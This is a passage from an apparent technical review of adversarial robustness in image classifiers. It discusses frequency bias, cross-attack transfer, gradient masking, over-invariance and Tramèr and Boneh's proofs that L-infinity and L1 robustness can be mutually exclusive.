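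This rules out the simplest version of the hypothesis, that a network's accuracy on a corruption depends on its sensitivity to the waves in that corruption. If that were true, the network trained on fog noise would have been more accurate on fog than the other network. A heat map of a network's sensitivity to low-frequency waves therefore may not predict its accuracy on a real low-frequency corruption.

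Yin and colleagues suggest that a network can learn to ignore the high frequencies, which carry fine detail, with a modest loss of accuracy, but cannot ignore the low frequencies in the same way. Photographs have most of their strength in the low frequencies, and accuracy falls much faster when a filter removes these than when it removes the high ones. On this view, their account explains the gains on noise better than the losses on fog, and they describe the connection as strongest for high-frequency corruptions.

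The spectrum also omits information that may matter, because it records the average strength of each wave in the change but not how the waves line up with each other or with the picture. Reducing contrast weakens all the waves already in an image, while random noise with the same spectrum strengthens some and weakens others, which produces a very different picture. Training on one kind of change therefore doesn't necessarily prepare a network for the other, even if their spectra are identical.

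### Low-frequency attacks on adversarially trained networks

Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019), in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, studied attackers who can use only certain frequencies. At every step of the attack and again at the end, they split the perturbation into waves with the discrete cosine transform, deleted the frequencies the attacker could not use, and converted the rest back into pixels. They compared attackers limited to low frequencies with attackers limited to the same number of middle, high or randomly chosen frequencies.

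The attacks targeted ImageNet networks, including the strongest adversarially trained one available to the researchers. They also targeted the four best defences from a 2017 competition, which added a preprocessing step to that network. Ordinary attacks had a perturbation limit of 16 on the 0-to-255 scale. In the main comparisons, the low-frequency attacker could use only 18.3% of the frequency components.

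The low-frequency attack was stronger than attacks restricted to other frequencies in every setting. Against the adversarially trained network, it also beat an unrestricted attack when both took a single step. With ten steps, the unrestricted attack did as well because it succeeded almost every time. Against an undefended network, restricting the attack to low frequencies made it weaker. The preprocessing steps gave almost no extra protection against low-frequency attacks, and the competition's winning entry gave none.

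Sharma and colleagues conclude that the adversarially trained networks were roughly as vulnerable to low-frequency attacks as undefended networks. That is a failure to protect, so it belongs in the "no change" category, not under negative transfer. Because the training blocked other attacks, an attacker gains by switching to low frequencies even if low-frequency attacks are no easier than before. The comparison also cannot separate a small change in vulnerability from a difference between architectures, because the undefended network was a NASNet and the adversarially trained one was an Inception-ResNet.

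"Low frequency" also covers different ranges in the two studies. Sharma and colleagues' main setting included waves with up to about 63 cycles across the image, and their strictest setting still allowed about 15. Yin and colleagues found the loss in waves with no more than one cycle. An adversarially trained network could be worse than an undefended one at the lowest frequencies and better at somewhat higher ones, and a test over a wide band would average the two results.

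On CIFAR-10, Sharma and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained network that misclassified 12.9% of clean images. The unrestricted attack succeeded on 54.6% of images. As they limited the attack to a narrower band of low frequencies, its success rate fell steadily, reaching 26.5% with only the lowest 4 of 32 frequencies along each axis, so the restriction gave the attacker no advantage on these small images. Without matching figures for an undefended network, these results cannot show whether adversarial training made the network more vulnerable to the lowest-frequency perturbations.

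### Pushing a network towards one end of the spectrum

Chan, Ong and Tan (2022), in *How Does Frequency Bias Affect the Robustness of Neural Image Classifiers*, changed the frequency preference of the network itself. They started from the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel. A Fourier transform of the gradient gives the strength M of each frequency in it, and for a single row of the result they defined the low-frequency bias as

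B = M₁^α₁ × M₂^α₂ × … × M_l^α_l

The exponents α fall evenly from +1 for the lowest frequency to −1 for the highest. With three frequencies of strengths 8, 4 and 2, the exponents are 1, 0 and −1, so B is 8 × 1 × ½ = 4. If the strengths were equal, B would be 1. The full score is the sum of the values for all rows and columns. Training added −λ · log B to the usual loss, so a positive λ pushed the network towards low frequencies and a negative λ pushed it towards high ones.

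They applied this to CIFAR-10 networks trained against the one-step fast gradient sign method.

| Accuracy | Undefended | Adversarially trained, pushed to high frequencies | Adversarially trained, no push | Adversarially trained, pushed to low frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 93.1% | 83.2% | 84.8% | 79.9% |
| Fog | 86.2% | 67.2% | 63.0% | 56.6% |
| Contrast | 75.1% | 50.9% | 44.1% | 42.0% |
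| Gaussian noise | 48.7% | 62.9% | 69.4% | 76.6% |

The changes in accuracy fit the hypothesis in both directions. Pushing a model toward high frequencies is the more informative test, because accuracy on fog and contrast rose while accuracy on clean images fell. Pushing a model toward low frequencies lowered accuracy on clean images by 5 points, which could account for all of the loss on contrast and most of the loss on fog.

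Two features of the experiment weaken the evidence. First, accuracy on fog and contrast had a standard deviation of 3 to 4 points between training runs, both in the unpushed networks and in those pushed to high frequencies. That is about as large as the 4-point gain on fog. Second, the pushes affected more than frequency. The unpushed networks had an accuracy of 0.01% under a strong PGD attack, so the one-step training had failed to make them robust, while the networks pushed to low frequencies had an accuracy of 46.3%. The networks in the last column are therefore adversarially robust as well as biased towards low frequencies, and either property might explain their results.

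Models lost 23 points on fog and 31 on contrast after adversarial training without a push to high frequencies. Adding the push recovered only about a fifth of each loss, though a stronger push might recover more.

When Chan and colleagues pushed an undefended network mildly towards low frequencies, accuracy on Gaussian noise rose from 48.7% to 54.3%. Accuracy on fog hardly changed (86.2% to 86.6%), and accuracy on contrast fell by less than 2 points. They point out that this network's gradients were not concentrated at the very lowest frequencies, unlike those of the adversarially trained networks. They also note that stronger pushes did concentrate the gradients there and gave worse results overall.

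Their data also show that the frequency content of a corruption does not by itself predict how much adversarial training lowers accuracy on it. When they applied the same low-frequency score to the corruptions, contrast scored 12.14, between saturation, which alters the strength of colours, at 12.28 and brightness at 12.01. Yet adversarial training with PGD lowered accuracy by 34 points on contrast, but by only 13 on saturation and 16 on brightness, close to the 14-point loss on clean images. One possible reason is that the changes in saturation and brightness may be too mild to expose a weakness, since they also did little harm to the undefended network.

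### Differences between datasets

Yin and colleagues also found that PGD attacks on an undefended CIFAR-10 network had much more high-frequency content than photographs do, while attacks on an adversarially trained network had a spectrum similar to photographs. This suggested that adversarial training moves a network's weak points from high frequencies to low ones.

In *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* (2021), Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues found the same shift on CIFAR-10 but not on ImageNet or its smaller version, TinyImageNet. On the two larger datasets, the frequencies that mattered most to an attack were already low or intermediate before adversarial training, which only concentrated them further. They also divided the spectrum into 64 bands and attacked the networks in one band at a time. On CIFAR-10, undefended networks were most vulnerable at high frequencies and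 adversarially trained ones at low frequencies. On the larger datasets, adversarial training improved robustness across the whole spectrum but did not change the overall trend across frequencies.

These results are evidence against a simple shift from high to low frequencies as the cause of the fog and contrast losses. If that were the cause, the losses should be smallest on ImageNet, where Maiya and colleagues found no such shift, but in the corruption benchmarks they were far larger on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. The two sets of results could both be explained if the losses come from relying too heavily on a narrow range of low frequencies, whatever the network relied on before. The wide frequency bands could also hide a weakness confined to the lowest frequencies, since each band would cover hundreds of components on an ImageNet image.

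In another experiment, Maiya and colleagues randomly deleted parts of the spectrum during training, then tested the networks on complete images. Deleting 90% of the lowest quarter of frequencies lowered accuracy by about 2 points on CIFAR-10, 10 on TinyImageNet and 35 on ImageNet. Low frequencies therefore matter much more for learning ImageNet, which may be one reason the losses on fog and contrast are greater there.

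Sharma and colleagues left open whether robustness to low-frequency attacks is inherently difficult or whether adversarial training just rarely includes such attacks. Maiya and colleagues' results support the second explanation. They restricted the training attacks to chosen frequencies, and networks trained on low-frequency attacks resisted them well on all three datasets. Training on middle or high frequencies protected against a wider range of frequencies. For L-infinity attacks the restriction was only approximate, because taking the sign of the gradient creates some high-frequency content even when the gradient has none.

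Maiya and colleagues present this as evidence against Yin and colleagues, who they say had claimed that training on low-frequency perturbations gives no robustness to those frequencies. The two sets of results conflict less than that suggests. Yin and colleagues' training on fog noise did improve resistance to low-frequency waves, and it failed only on the fog corruption, which Maiya and colleagues did not test.

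Maiya and colleagues also varied how much of the training perturbation came from low frequencies. On ImageNet and TinyImageNet, models trained with a larger low-frequency share were generally more robust to attack and less accurate on clean images. On CIFAR-10, robustness rose at first and then fell steeply as that share grew. The experiment controls frequency directly, and it indicates that on larger images much of the loss in clean accuracy comes from defending the low frequencies.

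### Transformers and restored detail

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, compared convolutional networks with vision transformers. They attacked images from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, then passed them through low-pass filters of increasing width. For undefended convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, accuracy rose to about 40% as the filter widened, then fell to zero as it let in the high-frequency part of the attack. At the narrowest widths, accuracy was nearly the same on attacked and clean images, so the low-frequency part of the attack did little harm.

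By contrast, attacked images lowered the accuracy of undefended transformers by 10 to 20 points even when only the images' low frequencies remained. Chen and colleagues conclude that an attack's low and middle frequencies cause the errors in transformers, while its middle and high frequencies cause them in convolutional networks.

For adversarially trained convolutional networks, they also built hybrid images that combined the low frequencies of an attacked image with the high frequencies of the clean original, or the reverse. By varying the cutoff between low and high, they found that the attack's low and middle frequencies were the part that mattered, as in undefended transformers. Networks without adversarial training can therefore also be weak at low frequencies. Yin and colleagues' account starts from an undefended network that is weak mainly at high frequencies, which may not be true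 of transformers. The comparison included no adversarially trained transformers, so it does not show how such training would change one.

The hybrid images give direct evidence about which part of an attack causes errors, but less about what a network relies on in ordinary pictures. An attacker builds each perturbation from the network's own gradients, and Yin and colleagues warn that an attack's spectrum depends on how it is constructed.

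If adversarial training leaves networks too dependent on low frequencies, getting them to use high frequencies more might improve them. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Low-Frequency Bias*, confirmed the dependence. As they restored more of an image's frequencies, an undefended network's accuracy on clean images kept rising, while an adversarially trained network's accuracy soon levelled off. They then inserted a small module after the network's first layer. The module separates the high-frequency part of the layer's output, processes it with three extra convolutional layers and adds it back. An extra loss term keeps the network from ignoring this part.

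With standard PGD adversarial training on CIFAR-10, the module raised accuracy from 85.17% to 85.89% on clean images and from 51.69% to 53.76% under AutoAttack, a demanding combination of attacks. On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, it raised accuracy from 83.80% to 85.39% on clean images and from 54.69% to 57.55% under AutoAttack. With another form of adversarial training, the module lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 84.17% to 83.43%.

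Zhang and colleagues' gains are small, and the extra layers may account for some of them. They are still evidence that a network need not give up high-frequency information to resist attacks, though Chan and colleagues' results might suggest that it must. Some of the dependence on low frequencies may instead be a side effect of how adversarial training is usually done. However, accuracy on clean and attacked images is weak evidence of accuracy on foggy ones, and the fog-noise experiment is a reason not to assume that correcting a network's use of frequencies would also restore its accuracy in fog.

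## Attacks from a family the model was not trained on

The corruption benchmarks use changes that aren't designed to fool the model. Other studies have trained classifiers against one kind of attack and tested them against others. In a few clear cases, mostly on handwritten digits, the training made classifiers more vulnerable to the other attacks. Several other results look like harm but show only that the training didn't protect against those attacks.

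### The cross-attack grid

Researchers usually make such comparisons with a grid. They train one model for each kind and size of attack, then test every model against every attack. Each row gives one model's accuracies, and reading down a column compares different kinds of training against the same attack. A row for an undefended model is the baseline.

Kang and colleagues built a grid from five kinds of attack, each at six or seven sizes, with each size double the one before, for 32 attacks in all. They trained ResNet-50 networks on 100 of ImageNet's classes, using images with 150,528 colour values each.

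| Attack | What the limit restricts | Smallest | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | Largest change to any colour value (0 to 255) | 1 | 32 |
| L2 | Euclidean length of the change | 150 | 4,800 |
| L1 | Sum of the absolute changes | 9,562.5 | 612,000 |
| JPEG | Largest change to any of the wave strengths that JPEG compression uses | 0.03125 | 1 |
| Elastic | Displacement of each pixel before smoothing | 0.25 | 16 |

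In each attack, the attacker picked one of the 99 wrong classes at random and tried to make the network classify the image as that class. Each network was trained only on attacked images, and the size of the attack varied at random between zero and that network's limit.

Training on elastic deformation with a limit of 4 or more generally raised accuracy against elastic attacks of that size and lowered it against all other attacks. Kang and colleagues present this as evidence that robustness to large perturbations of one kind can hurt robustness to other kinds, but they do not state the baseline. The result is negative transfer if the baseline is an undefended network. If they are instead comparing with networks trained on milder elastic attacks, the strongly trained network lost some of the robustness that milder training had provided, but may still have resisted the other attacks better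 than an undefended one.

The gain against elastic attacks is also uncertain, because some of it may come from a weak test. Finding the worst deformation is hard, and Kang and colleagues were not confident that their search had found it, even though they used 100 steps per image in testing instead of the 50 they used for other attacks.

They also compared L2 training (limits from 300 to 4,800) with L-infinity training (limits from 1 to 16). The L2-trained networks were slightly less accurate against L-infinity attacks and more accurate against everything else. The limits are roughly comparable, since an L2 change of 4,800 spread evenly over an image moves each colour value by about 12. The pattern held for every L-infinity limit at which training helped, so it does not depend on which L2 limit is compared with which L-infinity limit. Because both sets of networks were adversarially trained,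 the result bears on which defence to choose but does not show that L-infinity training made a network more vulnerable to anything.

### Rotations and shifts

Engstrom and colleagues' L-infinity-trained MNIST network is a clearer case of negative transfer. It almost always failed under the worst combination of rotation and shift. They also tested rotations and shifts separately, which helps show where the training reduced robustness.

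| Worst case within the limits | Undefended | L-infinity-trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, clean | 99.31% | 98.65% | −0.66 |
| MNIST, rotation | 70.98% | 72.03% | +1.05 |
| MNIST, shift | 89.80% | 34.13% | −55.67 |
| MNIST, both | 26.02% | 1.20% | −24.82 |
| CIFAR-10, clean | 92.62% | 80.21% | −12.41 |
| CIFAR-10, rotation | 24.71% | 20.98% | −3.73 |
| CIFAR-10, shift | 66.17% | 59.02% | −7.15 |
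| CIFAR-10, both | 2.80% | 6.02% | +3.22 |

On MNIST, the adversarial training hardly affected accuracy under rotation. It did harm mainly under worst-case shifts of at most three pixels. Under random shifts, accuracy fell only from 98.61% to 93.72%, so averaging over shifts would have made a serious weakness look minor.

The CIFAR-10 results are much weaker evidence of harm. Adversarial training did reduce accuracy under the worst rotation and under the worst shift, which is negative transfer by definition, but it reduced accuracy on clean images by more. The hardened network did slightly better than the undefended one under the worst combination of the two, though its accuracy was still only 6.02%. Engstrom and colleagues conclude that robustness to pixel changes and robustness to geometric changes are largely independent.

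Random cropping may explain part of the difference between the datasets. Standard CIFAR-10 training includes cropping, which shifts the picture. Without it, an undefended network's accuracy under the worst shift dropped from 66.17% to 46.07%. Standard MNIST training doesn't include cropping, so nothing in it would counteract a growing sensitivity to shifts. A network can learn to handle shifts, though. When Engstrom and colleagues trained one on randomly rotated and shifted digits, its accuracy under the worst combination of rotation and shift was 95.79%.

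### Changing a few pixels completely

An L0 limit caps how many pixels an attacker may change, but each of those pixels can go all the way from black to white. Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, tested the L-infinity-trained network of Mądry and colleagues under L-infinity, L2 and L0 limits. They ran many attacks and counted an image as misclassified if any of them succeeded. For comparison, they also tested a network that had no adversarial training but first turned every pixel fully black or fully white.

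| Attack and limit (brightness from 0 to 1) | Undefended | Black-and-white input | L-infinity-trained | Effect of L-infinity training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity, 0.3 | 0% | 64% | 88% | Intended gain |
| L2, 1.5 | 8% | 3% | 35% | Improvement |
| L0, 12 pixels | 19% | 38% | 0% | Negative transfer |

Schott and colleagues describe the adversarially trained network as highly susceptible to both L2 and L0 attacks, but only its L0 result is worse than the undefended network's. The median number of pixels needed to fool it was 4, compared with 9 for the undefended network. Even an attack that only scattered random black and white pixels needed a median of 13.5 pixels to fool it, compared with 44 for the undefended network. Accuracy on clean images was nearly the same, at 98.8% for the adversarially trained network and 99.1% for the undefended one, so a general decline in accuracy cannot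 explain the lower L0 robustness.

Thresholding doesn't seem to explain the weakness to L0 attacks either, though it is probably why this network has poor accuracy in random noise. Turning every pixel black or white raised accuracy under L0 attacks from 19% to 38%, so L-infinity training must have done something more. One possible explanation comes from Tramèr and Boneh, who prove that, in a simple classification problem, a model can resist L-infinity changes only by relying on a feature that a concentrated change can reverse.

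### Badly matched attack sizes

Kang and colleagues showed that a poor choice of attack sizes can mislead. They removed the smaller L1, elastic and JPEG attacks and the larger L-infinity and L2 attacks from their own grid. The remaining results wrongly suggested that L1 attacks were stronger than L-infinity, L2 and JPEG attacks, and that training on other attacks gave almost no protection against elastic deformation. In the full grid, training on other attacks did protect networks against weak elastic deformations.

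A perturbation size that is too large can also hide harm. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, used Schott and colleagues' L0 attack with a limit of 25 pixels instead of 12. An undefended network and an L-infinity-trained one both scored 0%. The trained network could not score lower than the undefended one, so the negative transfer visible at 12 pixels disappeared. Strong attacks reduce most undefended networks to nearly zero accuracy, so harm under such attacks will often show up only at small sizes.

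The choice of limit can reverse the ranking of two defences. Schott and colleagues proposed Binary ABS, a classifier that turns pixels black or white, models what the digits of each class look like, and picks the class that best accounts for the image. Under L-infinity attacks with a limit of 0.3, Binary ABS scored 77% and the L-infinity-trained network, which was trained with that limit, scored 88%. With a limit of 0.4, Tramèr and colleagues report 60% for Binary ABS and 7% for the L-infinity-trained network.

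### Gradient masking

Attacks such as PGD follow the gradient, so they fail when the gradient is misleading. In gradient masking, damaging inputs exist but the gradient does not lead towards them. For example, suppose a network applies a threshold that treats every pixel below 0.5 as black. Raising a black pixel to 0.1 has no effect on the output, so the gradient for that pixel is zero and does not indicate that raising it to 0.6 would change the answer.

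Schott and colleagues' L2 tests show how large the resulting error can be. Under an L2 version of PGD, the L-infinity-trained network was 88% accurate and the undefended one 13%, an apparent gain of 75 points. Under the Boundary Attack, which relies only on the labels a network returns, the L-infinity-trained network's accuracy dropped to 37%. With all L2 attacks combined, the two networks scored 35% and 8%, so the real gain was at most 27 points. Tramèr and Boneh likewise found that L-infinity training on MNIST masks gradients for attacks in other norms.

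Gradient-based search can fail for other reasons too, and its errors can either hide harm or falsely suggest it. The search tends to get stuck on rotations and shifts, which hid the harm to Engstrom and colleagues' MNIST network. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under gradient search was 62.69% for the undefended network and only 33.24% for the hardened one, although exhaustive grid search showed that hardening had slightly improved accuracy. Gradient search had missed failures on about 60% of the test images for the undefended network but only about 27% for the hardened one, so the two scores partly measure how well the search worked on each network.

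### One perturbation for every image

An attacker can apply a universal perturbation, one pattern for every image, by putting a semi-transparent sticker on a camera lens. *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training* (Mummadi, Brox and Metzen, 2018) adapts adversarial training to this threat. The method splits each training batch into small groups and uses the gradient of each group's average loss to compute one perturbation for all its images. With one image per group, this is ordinary adversarial training. Larger groups make the perturbations more like universal ones and take about the same amount of computation.

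They tested the method on Cityscapes, a set of street photographs in which a network labels every pixel with a category such as road, building or vegetation. The attacker tried to make the network output a chosen false scene. Each score below is the smallest L-infinity limit, on the 0-to-255 scale, at which an attack made 95% of the pixels match that scene, so a higher score means a more robust network.

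| Training | Universal perturbation | Image-specific perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 19.9 | about 3 |
| Standard adversarial training | 62.5 | 11 |
| Shared adversarial training | 111.7 | 5.9 |

Shared training nearly doubled robustness to universal perturbations compared with standard adversarial training, but roughly halved robustness to image-specific ones. This is a trade-off between two defences rather than negative transfer, because the network with shared training was still about twice as robust to image-specific attacks as the undefended network.

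Mummadi and colleagues suggest that training on shared perturbations mostly teaches a network to resist added structure. A universal attack has to work on pictures the attacker has not seen, so it can only add false structure, whereas an image-specific attack can also weaken what is already in a picture, such as the edges of a windowsill. Some of the difference in robustness may also come from the perturbation limits, which they set at 8 for standard training and 30 for shared training to give the two hardened networks similar performance on clean images.

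### Over-invariance

All of these tests assume that the attacked image keeps its correct label. If a change turns a 3 into a 5, the network ought to change its answer, and a hardened network may fail to do so. This failure is over-invariance. Let f(x) be the network's label for an image x, and O(x) the label that people give it. An altered image x* exposes over-invariance if

f(x*) = f(x),  O(x*) ≠ O(x)  and  ‖x* − x‖ ≤ ε

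The extreme case is a classifier that labels every input "7". No perturbation can change its output, but it misclassifies all the other digits.

Adversarial training can cause over-invariance because it attaches the original label to every image within the perturbation limit. On MNIST, a limit of 0.4 lets an attacker fade a white stroke to 0.6 and draw a new one at 0.4. If people read the result as a different digit, training has taught the network a wrong answer. A smaller limit may not solve the problem, because the norms used to measure perturbations do not match human perception. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) shows two alterations to a photograph of a tennis ball. One has an L2 size of 24.3 and is nearly invisible, while the other has a size of 23.2 but removes the ball and leaves a strawberry.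 Any L2 limit large enough to include the first also includes the second.

Testing hardened networks required altered digits that people would read differently. For each of 100 MNIST test images, a program rotated, shifted, sheared and resized training digits of other classes to find the closest match, then moved the test image towards that match within the perturbation limit. For the L0 version, the program dropped changes that did not help to alter the digit, leaving an average of about 26 changed pixels in the successful images. Forty people then labelled a mix of altered and ordinary digits.

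Tramèr and colleagues extended the study to a larger L-infinity limit and to digits that one of them altered by hand. They counted an alteration as successful if at least 70% of the people agreed on a new label. The program succeeded on 55% of the L0 images, 21% of the L-infinity images with a limit of 0.3, and 37% of those with a limit of 0.4. The alterations made by hand succeeded 88% of the time at the 0.4 limit.

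They then checked how often each network gave the label that people gave, using only altered images that people had read as a new digit:

| Agreement with people's new label | Undefended | L-infinity-trained | L2-trained | Binary ABS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 images | 80% | 56% | 27% | 47% |
| L-infinity images, limit 0.3 | 33% | 0% | 5% | 0% |
| L-infinity images, limit 0.4 | 51% | 16% | 19% | 8% |

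Every hardened network agreed with people less often than the undefended one, which appears to be negative transfer. Binary ABS had no adversarial training, so the problem seems to come with robustness itself rather than with adversarial training in particular. But the samples are small, and at a limit of 0.3 the gap between 33% and 0% is about seven images.

The undefended baseline is a bigger weakness. In Jacobsen and colleagues' version of the test, the hardened networks had the same scores on L0 images, but the undefended network scored 54% instead of 80% on those images, and 0% instead of 33% on the L-infinity images with a limit of 0.3. Compared with that network, L-infinity training did no harm, while L2 training still halved agreement on the L0 images. Tramèr and colleagues' undefended network was a ResNet-18, a different design from the hardened ones, so part of the gap in their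 table may come from architecture.

In a further experiment that avoids this problem, Tramèr and colleagues trained a series of MNIST networks of one design with L-infinity limits ranging from 0 to 0.4. Networks trained with larger limits agreed with people less often about the altered digits, and even limits below 0.1 made agreement worse than with no adversarial training. The harm also extended to changes larger than the training limit. A network trained with a limit of 0.2 was only 6% accurate against ordinary attacks of size 0.3, yet it was more over-invariant than an undefended network on altered digits of that size and larger.

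A network with a mathematical guarantee of robustness can still be over-invariant. Tramèr and colleagues tested a network that was proven to keep its correct answer on 87% of MNIST test images under any L-infinity change of up to 0.4. The program had altered 100 images within that limit, and people still read some of them as the original digit. On all 100, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the 50 images altered by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time, about the same as guessing among ten digits. The proof is correct, but it assumes that the right label never changes within the limit.

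This problem does not show up in accuracy on clean digits. MNIST digits are centred and straightened, so the test set may contain nothing like the altered images, and a network can do well using cues that people would not rely on. The number of bright pixels, for instance, helps to identify an 8 in MNIST and survives L-infinity changes of 0.4. Tramèr and colleagues added small rotations and shifts to adversarial training, which makes such cues less useful. The networks then agreed with people more often, but those trained against large perturbations still did worse than an undefended one.

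Ordinary networks can be over-invariant too. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) could alter the class-specific content of almost any MNIST or ImageNet image without changing an ordinary network's hidden activations, the values it computes on the way to its answer. Tramèr and colleagues cite later work in which such alterations were harder to find for robust networks. Hardening may therefore make a network's hidden activations more responsive to meaningful changes while making its final answers less responsive to them.

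The human-labelled tests cover only MNIST, where networks can resist unusually large changes. Tramèr and colleagues expect the same trade-off on photographs once networks become robust enough. For CIFAR-10, they cite studies in which L-infinity changes of 25 and 32 on the 0-to-255 scale misled people or blended one class into another. The usual training limit for CIFAR-10 is 8.

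## Proofs that some families cannot be resisted together

Experiments on particular networks leave open whether a better-trained network could resist both kinds of attack. Tramèr and Boneh prove that no classifier can resist both small L-infinity changes and small L1 changes in an artificial problem simple enough to analyse completely. The proof depends on the data and on the sizes of the attacks, which limits how much it explains about real images.

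### One strong feature and many weak ones

The problem is the one Tsipras and colleagues used to study clean accuracy. A label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each input has d + 1 features:

x₀ = y with probability p₀, and −y otherwise

xᵢ = yη + noise, for i = 1 to d

Each feature has independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation 1. Because η is small, each weak feature provides very little information about the label.

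With d = 10,000, η = 0.02 and p₀ = 0.95, the sign of one weak feature matches the label only 50.8% of the time. The sum of all the weak features averages 200y with a standard deviation of 100, so its sign matches the label about 97.7% of the time, slightly more often than the strong feature does.

An attacker can reverse a feature by making it look as it would for the opposite label. That means moving x₀ by 2, or moving every weak feature by 2η = 0.04. The cost depends on the norm:

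| Change | L-infinity size | L1 size |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse the strong feature | 2 | 2 |
| Reverse all the weak features | 0.04 | 400 |

With an L-infinity limit of 0.04, an attacker can reverse all the weak features but barely move the strong one. With an L1 limit of 2, an attacker can reverse the strong feature but hardly affect the sum of the weak ones. Here is how four rules perform under the worst change within each limit:

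| Rule | Clean accuracy | L-infinity, 0.04 | L1, 2 | Average error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sign(x₀) | 95.0% | 95.0% | 0% | 52.5% |
| sign(x₁ + … + x_d) | 97.7% | 2.3% | 97.6% | 50.1% |
| sign(73.6·x₀ + x₁ + … + x_d) | 99.2% | 9.3% | 87.3% | 51.7% |
| Always answer +1 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |

The L-infinity attack shifts the second rule's sum by 0.04 × 10,000 = 400, moving its average from 200y to −200y, so the rule is now wrong as often as it used to be right. The L1 attack shifts the sum by only 2, a fiftieth of its standard deviation.

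The third rule weighs all the features by the evidence they carry, and no rule is more accurate on clean inputs. Ordinary training would approach it with enough data. Training against the L-infinity attack would favour the first rule, which scores 95% under that attack, the highest any rule can reach. Moving from the third rule to the first lowers clean accuracy by about 4 points, but accuracy under the L1 attack drops from 87.3% to 0%. This is negative transfer, since the fall in clean accuracy is too small to explain the drop under the L1 attack.

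This happens because training changes which features the classifier uses. Tsipras and colleagues called x₀ the robust feature and the others non-robust, which is correct for L-infinity changes. For L1 changes, x₀ is non-robust and the others are robust. A feature is robust only relative to a perturbation family, so training a classifier to resist one family can make it rely on the feature that another family can most easily reverse.

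### Mutually exclusive perturbations

Let R(f; S) be the share of inputs on which some change in the family S makes the classifier f wrong. For a problem with two labels, Tramèr and Boneh call families A and B mutually exclusive perturbations if every classifier f satisfies

½ · [R(f; A) + R(f; B)] ≥ ½

No classifier can have an average error across A and B below one half, the same average error as a classifier that ignores its input. If a classifier's error under A is 5%, its error under B must be at least 95%. An attacker who can choose the worse family for each input causes an error of at least one half.

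They prove in Theorem 1 that, for this problem, robustness to L-infinity changes of up to 2η and robustness to L1 changes of up to 2 are mutually exclusive. This holds for every possible classifier, including neural networks of any size trained on unlimited data.

The proof compares two attacked inputs. The first is labelled +1, and the L-infinity attacker reverses its weak features, so the strong feature points to +1 and the weak ones to −1. The second is labelled −1, and the L1 attacker reverses its strong feature, which produces the same pattern. The two kinds of attacked input have exactly the same distribution but different correct labels, so any answer that is right for one is wrong for the other. The same holds with the labels exchanged. A classifier's accuracies under the two attacks therefore add up to 100%, and its average error is 50%.

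The attacks in the proof are fixed, and an attacker who adapts to the classifier can do more damage. The fixed L1 attack always reverses x₀, so it corrects sign(x₀) on the 5% of inputs where x₀ was misleading and leaves the classifier 5% accurate. An adaptive attacker leaves those inputs unchanged and reduces accuracy to 0%, which is why the table gives this rule an average error of 52.5% rather than 50%.

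### Dual norms in linear classifiers

The conflict between L-infinity and L1 has an older counterpart in linear classifiers, which multiply each feature by a weight and add up the results to get a score. An L-infinity attacker with limit ε can lower the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, while an L1 attacker with the same limit can lower it by ε times the largest absolute weight. The two norms are called duals because limiting the attack in one makes the damage depend on the size of the weights in the other. The L2 norm is its own dual. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the same rule for the first-order effect of an attack on any model, with the gradient in place of the weights.

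Two rules with four weights each show the effect:

| Weights | Damage from L-infinity changes of 0.5 | Damage from L1 changes of 2 | Damage from L2 changes of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

Concentrating the weight on one feature halves the damage from the L-infinity attack and doubles that from the L1 attack. The L2 attack does the same damage either way.

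A support vector machine is a linear classifier trained by minimizing a loss plus a penalty on the size of its weights. In *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008) proved that, under mild conditions, this is equivalent to dropping the penalty and minimizing the loss under the worst changes to the training data, with the changes measured in the dual of the norm used for the penalty. Their result limits the total change across all the training examples, whereas adversarial training limits the change to each image separately.

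Demontis, Russu and colleagues (2017) showed in *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings* that the best protection against L1 attacks is a penalty on the largest weight, which spreads the weights evenly. They also showed that the best protection against L-infinity attacks is a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights, which sets many weights to zero. They tested the L1 claim on spam filters, where an attacker changes a few words, and on detectors of malicious PDF files, where an attacker adds keywords. In both, the classifier with the penalty on its largest weight lost accuracy most slowly as the number of changes grew. They ran no experiments with L-infinity attacks.

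This trade-off does not prove that resisting both attacks is impossible. A linear classifier can resist both if its scores are far enough from zero that neither attack changes their sign. Demontis and colleagues propose a weighted average of the two penalties as a compromise. It gave reasonable protection against the L1 attacks with far fewer non-zero weights. Theorem 1 is stronger because it also rules out non-linear classifiers, but only for one problem and one pair of limits. Tramèr and Boneh extend it to other pairs of dual norms, but not to L2 paired with itself. In the worked example, reversing all the weak features takes an L2 change of 4, compared with 2 for the strong feature, and this ratio stays the same however many weak features there are.

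### Rotations and shifts

Tramèr and Boneh also prove a conflict between L-infinity changes and rotations or shifts. They arrange the features in a grid, like pixels, and make the strong feature noisy too, so that it follows a normal distribution with mean y. In the worked example its standard deviation would be 0.5. The weak features all have the same distribution, so an attacker who moves the picture can gain only by changing the strong feature's position. The proof represents a small rotation or shift as a rearrangement that sends the strong feature to one of N positions. Shifts of up to three pixels in each direction give N = 7 × 7 = 49.

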